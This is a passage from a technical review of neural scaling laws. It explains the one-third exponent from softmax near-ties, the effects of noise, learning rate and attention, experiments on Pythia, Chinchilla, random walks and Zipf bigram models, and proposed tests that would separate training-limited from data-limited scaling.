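excess loss ≈ ρ ∫ ln(1 + e^(−κΔ)) dΔ = (π²/12)·ρ/κ.

Gradient descent increases κ at a rate proportional to the steepness of the loss, which is proportional to 1/κ². If t is training time, then

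dκ/dt ∝ 1/κ², so κ³ ∝ t, κ ∝ t^(1/3) and excess loss ∝ 1/κ ∝ t^(−1/3).

Doubling the scores halves the loss but takes eight times as long, because only inputs with uncertain predictions change the weights, and there are fewer and fewer of them. Training time here means the sum of the learning rates over all steps, which is proportional to the number of steps when the learning rate is constant.

The power law requires peaked targets and inputs on which the two best outcomes nearly tie. Liu and colleagues give the example of "my favorite pet is a", after which "dog" and "cat" may be equally likely. If the targets are flat, the loss is about ½(κ* − κ)², and the gap between κ and κ* closes exponentially. The student must also still be far from the teacher, so the power law ends when κ gets close to κ*.

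Numerical tests mostly support the derivation. With κ* = 100, the calculated loss fell as κ^(−1.15) and its slope as κ^(−2.26), which implies a time exponent of about 0.35. Giving the inputs or the teacher's weights a power-law spectrum left the exponent at 1/3. When the student instead learned the scores directly under squared error, without softmax, the loss depended on the spectrum, falling exponentially for inputs of equal variance and as a power law for inputs with a steep enough power-law spectrum, as in theories of kernels with fixed components.

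In one experiment, a penalty on large weights stopped the scores from growing, but the loss still fell with an exponent of 1/3. The student was improving by rotating its weights towards the teacher's, a case the derivation doesn't cover.

### Noise and the learning rate

A student whose weights are proportional to the teacher's always ranks the outcomes correctly, so its error rate is zero even when its scores are small. The derivation therefore doesn't show how the error rate falls. In *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) added the noise that comes from training on small batches of fresh examples, which keeps pushing the student's weights off the teacher's direction. At a constant learning rate, the part of the weights perpendicular to the teacher's settles at a fixed size while the aligned part grows as t^(1/3).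 The angle between student and teacher and the error rate therefore both shrink as t^(−1/3).

If the learning rate instead falls as t^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1, the error rate has the exponent (2 + γ)/6 and the loss has the exponent (1 − γ)/3, where t now counts steps. With γ = 1/2, these are 5/12 and 1/6. Raising γ therefore increases the error-rate exponent and decreases the loss exponent, even though the data stay the same. With γ above 1, learning eventually stops and both curves level off.

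This task has a fixed number of parameters and no label noise. With two classes, the examples contain enough information for an ideal Bayesian predictor's log loss to fall as 1/n, but with this kind of training the loss falls only as 1/n^(1/3).

The results are harder to see in real data. On real image labels, the error levelled off long before the predicted power law could appear. Kühn and colleagues measured how often the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's most probable token was wrong. After they subtracted a fitted floor from this error rate, the exponent was compatible with 1/3.

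### From the output layer to attention

It's less clear that the output layer of a language model meets the law's conditions. Liu, Liu and colleagues estimated how peaked its targets are from the loss floor of 1.69 nats in DeepMind's original fit. If the target scores followed a normal distribution, they would need a spread of at least 6.87 to give an average entropy that low. The power law starts only when the student's spread exceeds about √(2 ln M), where M is the vocabulary size, or 4.55 for the vocabulary in their example. The student's spread must be well above 4.55 but well below the targets' spread, κ*. If κ* is close to 6.87, almost no values meet both conditions. Real scores don't follow a normal distribution, so both numbers are rough.

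Language models also use softmax in their attention heads. At each position, a head scores the tokens so far, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and takes a weighted average of information from those tokens. To pick out one particular token, it must put almost all its weight there. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, studied a small network with one softmax in the middle and another at the end. The loss fell with an exponent of 1/3 whenever at least one of the two had to learn peaked probabilities, and much faster when neither did.

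A softmax in the middle of a network has the same effect because the exponent doesn't depend on the loss function. Near-ties, whose share is proportional to 1/κ, still dominate the average for any loss that changes smoothly with the probabilities and is zero only when they match. If the rest of the network has already converged, it acts as such a loss for the softmax that is still learning.

In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, many attention heads in later layers were more sharply peaked than the output layer. Late in training, the scores of some heads were still growing with an exponent close to 1/3, while the output scores had stopped growing. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore then trained a 160-million-parameter model to match the output scores of a trained copy under squared error, which removes the output softmax from the loss. The output scores soon levelled off, but some attention scores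 kept growing, and the loss still fell with an exponent near 1/3 late in training.

This experiment rules out the output layer as the only cause. It also shows that a fitted exponent is weak evidence about the mechanism, since the earlier paper had used the same Pythia curves to argue for a bottleneck in the output layer. A more direct test would vary how sharply attention needs to focus and check whether the exponent changes.

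### From training steps to sample size

In one-pass training with the same learning rate and batch size b in every run, n is proportional to training time, so the one-third law gives β = 1/3. Engineers usually use larger batches in longer runs and raise the learning rate roughly as √b. Training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates, is then proportional to n/√b. If b grew as √n, training time would grow only as n^(3/4), and β would be 1/4. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that such differences may explain why DeepMind's original exponent, 0.28, was below 1/3.

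Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponent is always about 1/3 for current language models, and that the data and architecture affect only the constant factor. They fitted three families of models with the exponent fixed at 1/3. Each fit included a floor and terms for model size. They also reported fits with the exponent left free.

| Models | Data used in the fixed fit | Exponent when free | Loss from limited data or training after a trillion tokens, exponent 1/3 |
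|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Checkpoints of 8 models | 0.31–0.37 (4 models) | 0.22 nats |
| DeepMind's runs (Chinchilla) | 235 of 245 runs | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.11 nats |
| Farseer | 324 of 404 runs | 0.349 ± 0.009 | 0.09 nats |

The Pythia exponents describe loss against training time within a run, and the other two describe loss against sample size across runs. The freely fitted exponents are better evidence than the fits that fix the exponent at 1/3, which can look good even if the true value is somewhat different. The fits left out the runs that had seen the least data (DeepMind) or had the highest loss (Farseer). Liu and Gore chose how many runs to drop by minimising the uncertainty of the fitted constants, which favours the data that suit their formula. Other formulas fitted to DeepMind's runs give quite different exponents.

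If the exponent is fixed, the constant strongly affects how many tokens a model needs. Pythia's constant is about twice that of DeepMind's runs, so a Pythia model would need about eight times as many tokens to reduce this part of the loss to the same level. The comparison is rough because the two families used different text and tokenizers. Liu and Gore think Pythia's large, fixed batch size may partly explain its larger constant, and they recommend studying what determines the constants.

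They also conclude that steps limit pre-training more than data do. Once a data set is large and varied enough, further passes over it should reduce the loss much as new text would. Chai and Xiong's measurements on small models support this for two passes but not for eight, which suggests that repeated passes can replace new data only up to a point.

### Random walks on a graph

The one-third law is one way to get a power law from data that have none. Barkeshli and colleagues found other exponents in a simpler task. They linked each pair of 8,192 points with the same probability, which gave about 53,000 links. A walker starts at one point and repeatedly moves to a random linked point. A two-layer transformer predicts the next point from the walk so far. An ideal predictor needs only a list of the links. Each point has about 13 links, so the lowest possible loss is about 2.6 nats.

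The data contain no power law. All points are about equally common, and the memory of earlier points fades exponentially. The problem is also finite, with about 98,000 free probabilities to learn. Estimating them by counting how often each point follows each other point gives an excess loss that falls as 1/n. The transformers were trained in a single pass, with the learning rate tuned separately for each model size and sample size. After Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a floor for each network size, the average data exponent was 0.75.

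They then made the data gradually more like language. They counted how often each token follows each other token in web text and dropped all pairs that occurred five times or fewer. They generated sequences from the remaining 33 million pairs, so each token depended only on the one before it. They also trained small transformers on web text and used the text these transformers generated as training data.

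| Training data | Average data exponent |
|---|---|
| Random walk, about 1,000 points | 0.68 |
| Random walk, 8,192 points | 0.75 |
| Word pairs from web text | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.41 |

A finite problem can therefore have a fractional exponent over the measured range, as in the 510-feature version of Hutter's model. In that model, though, the fractional exponent comes from a spread of common and rare features. The random graph has no such spread, so the gap between 0.75 and 1 must come from the network or its training. The explanation is less clear for word pairs, because many pairs are rare and a learner that only counts would also learn them slowly.

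Liu and Gore cite these experiments as evidence that power laws can arise without power laws in the data, but the exponents are not 1/3. The one-third law may not apply to the random walk. The target spreads its probability evenly over about 13 points, and there are only 8,192 different situations to predict from, so there may be no near-ties of the kind that the derivation requires. No theory explains the value 0.75. That value may also be unstable, since the random-walk results depended on careful tuning and the fitted exponents changed with the range of n.

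### Training time with Zipf-distributed tokens

Without softmax, the frequencies of tokens can determine how long training takes. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, studied a model that predicts the next token from the current one using a table of weights, with one row for each token. It trains under squared error on a fixed data set and uses all the examples at every step. Each row learns at a speed proportional to the frequency pᵢ of its token. After t steps with a suitable learning rate, the share of the initial excess loss that remains is

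Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ/p₁)^(2t),

where p₁ is the frequency of the most common token.

This is almost Hutter's formula, with 2t in place of the sample size. For a Zipf distribution with tail exponent α, the loss therefore falls with training time as t^(−α/(1+α)), the same exponent that Hutter found for sample size. But t is the number of passes over the same data, so the result doesn't show how loss falls with more data. The two formulas agree because a model learns rare tokens late, whether it has to wait for them to appear or for many small updates to add up.

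Real word frequencies have α close to 0, so the loss does not fall as a power law in the number of steps. With a large vocabulary of M tokens, the share of the initial loss that remains after t steps is about 1 − ln(2t)/ln M. With 32,000 tokens, each tenfold increase in the number of steps removes about 22% of the initial loss, and reducing the loss to a tenth of its initial value takes several thousand steps. These predictions were close to Kunstner and Bach's measurements on pairs of tokens in web text.

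The optimiser changes this result. Sign descent, which researchers often use as a simple stand-in for Adam, moves every weight by the same amount whatever the size of its gradient. In the same model with α = 0 it needs only about 200 steps, because a token's rarity no longer slows its learning. When the frequencies fall more steeply, gradient descent scales better with vocabulary size than sign descent does. The exponent therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the data.

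### One third or the corpus

Both kinds of slowness can occur in the same model. Kühn and colleagues considered many sub-tasks with Zipf-distributed frequencies, each with its own softmax classifier. The error on each sub-task eventually falls with an exponent of 1/3, but the total error falls with the exponent

min(1/3, α/(1+α)).

If α is below 1/2, the rare sub-tasks determine the exponent, which is 0.2 for α = 1/4, as in Hutter's model. If α is above 1/2, training determines it. For α = 1, the sub-task frequencies alone would give an exponent of 1/2, but the total error falls with an exponent of only 1/3.

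For language, one estimate of the exponent is about 1/3 for all text, while Cagnetta and colleagues derived 0.14 to 0.19 from the statistics of two collections of text. The lower values don't contradict 1/3, because they describe a different quantity. The 1/3 law applies to a single pass through the data, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues made many passes over a fixed sample. They also fitted the total loss without a term for unavoidable loss, which lowers the exponent. A true exponent of 1/3 would look like 0.185 if about 56% of the loss were avoidable, and like 0.141 if about 42% were.

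Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories apply to different stages of training. Early on, a network's predictions are still flat, softmax is nearly linear, and the statistics of the data determine the exponent. Later the predictions become peaked and the one-third law applies. This explanation doesn't fit the experiments of Cagnetta and colleagues very well, because they trained their networks past the early stage, for as long as it helped.

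The two accounts also can't both hold at large n if they give different exponents for the excess loss. A network that sees each example once can't, on average, beat the best possible predictor with the same examples. If that predictor's excess loss fell only as n^(−0.185), the network's could not keep falling as n^(−1/3). If the best possible exponent is well above 1/3, as it is for Kühn's classifiers, the one-third law can hold for a single pass, and repeated passes should then lower the loss faster.

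The clearest test would be to train the same networks at each sample size twice, once with a single pass and once with as many passes as help. The two curves should have the same slope if the corpus sets the exponent, and the multi-pass curve should be steeper if training sets it. The text should have a known minimum error, which makes random walks and artificial grammars good candidates. Barkeshli and colleagues think allowing more than one pass might increase their exponents, but all their runs used one.

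Changing the batch size would be an easier test. Networks trained with ten times as many examples per step, but the same number of steps and the same learning rates, see ten times as much data in the same training time. The one-third law predicts almost no improvement if the original batches are already large enough for gradient noise to be small. If the amount of text is the limit, the loss should fall as much as it usually does with ten times more data.
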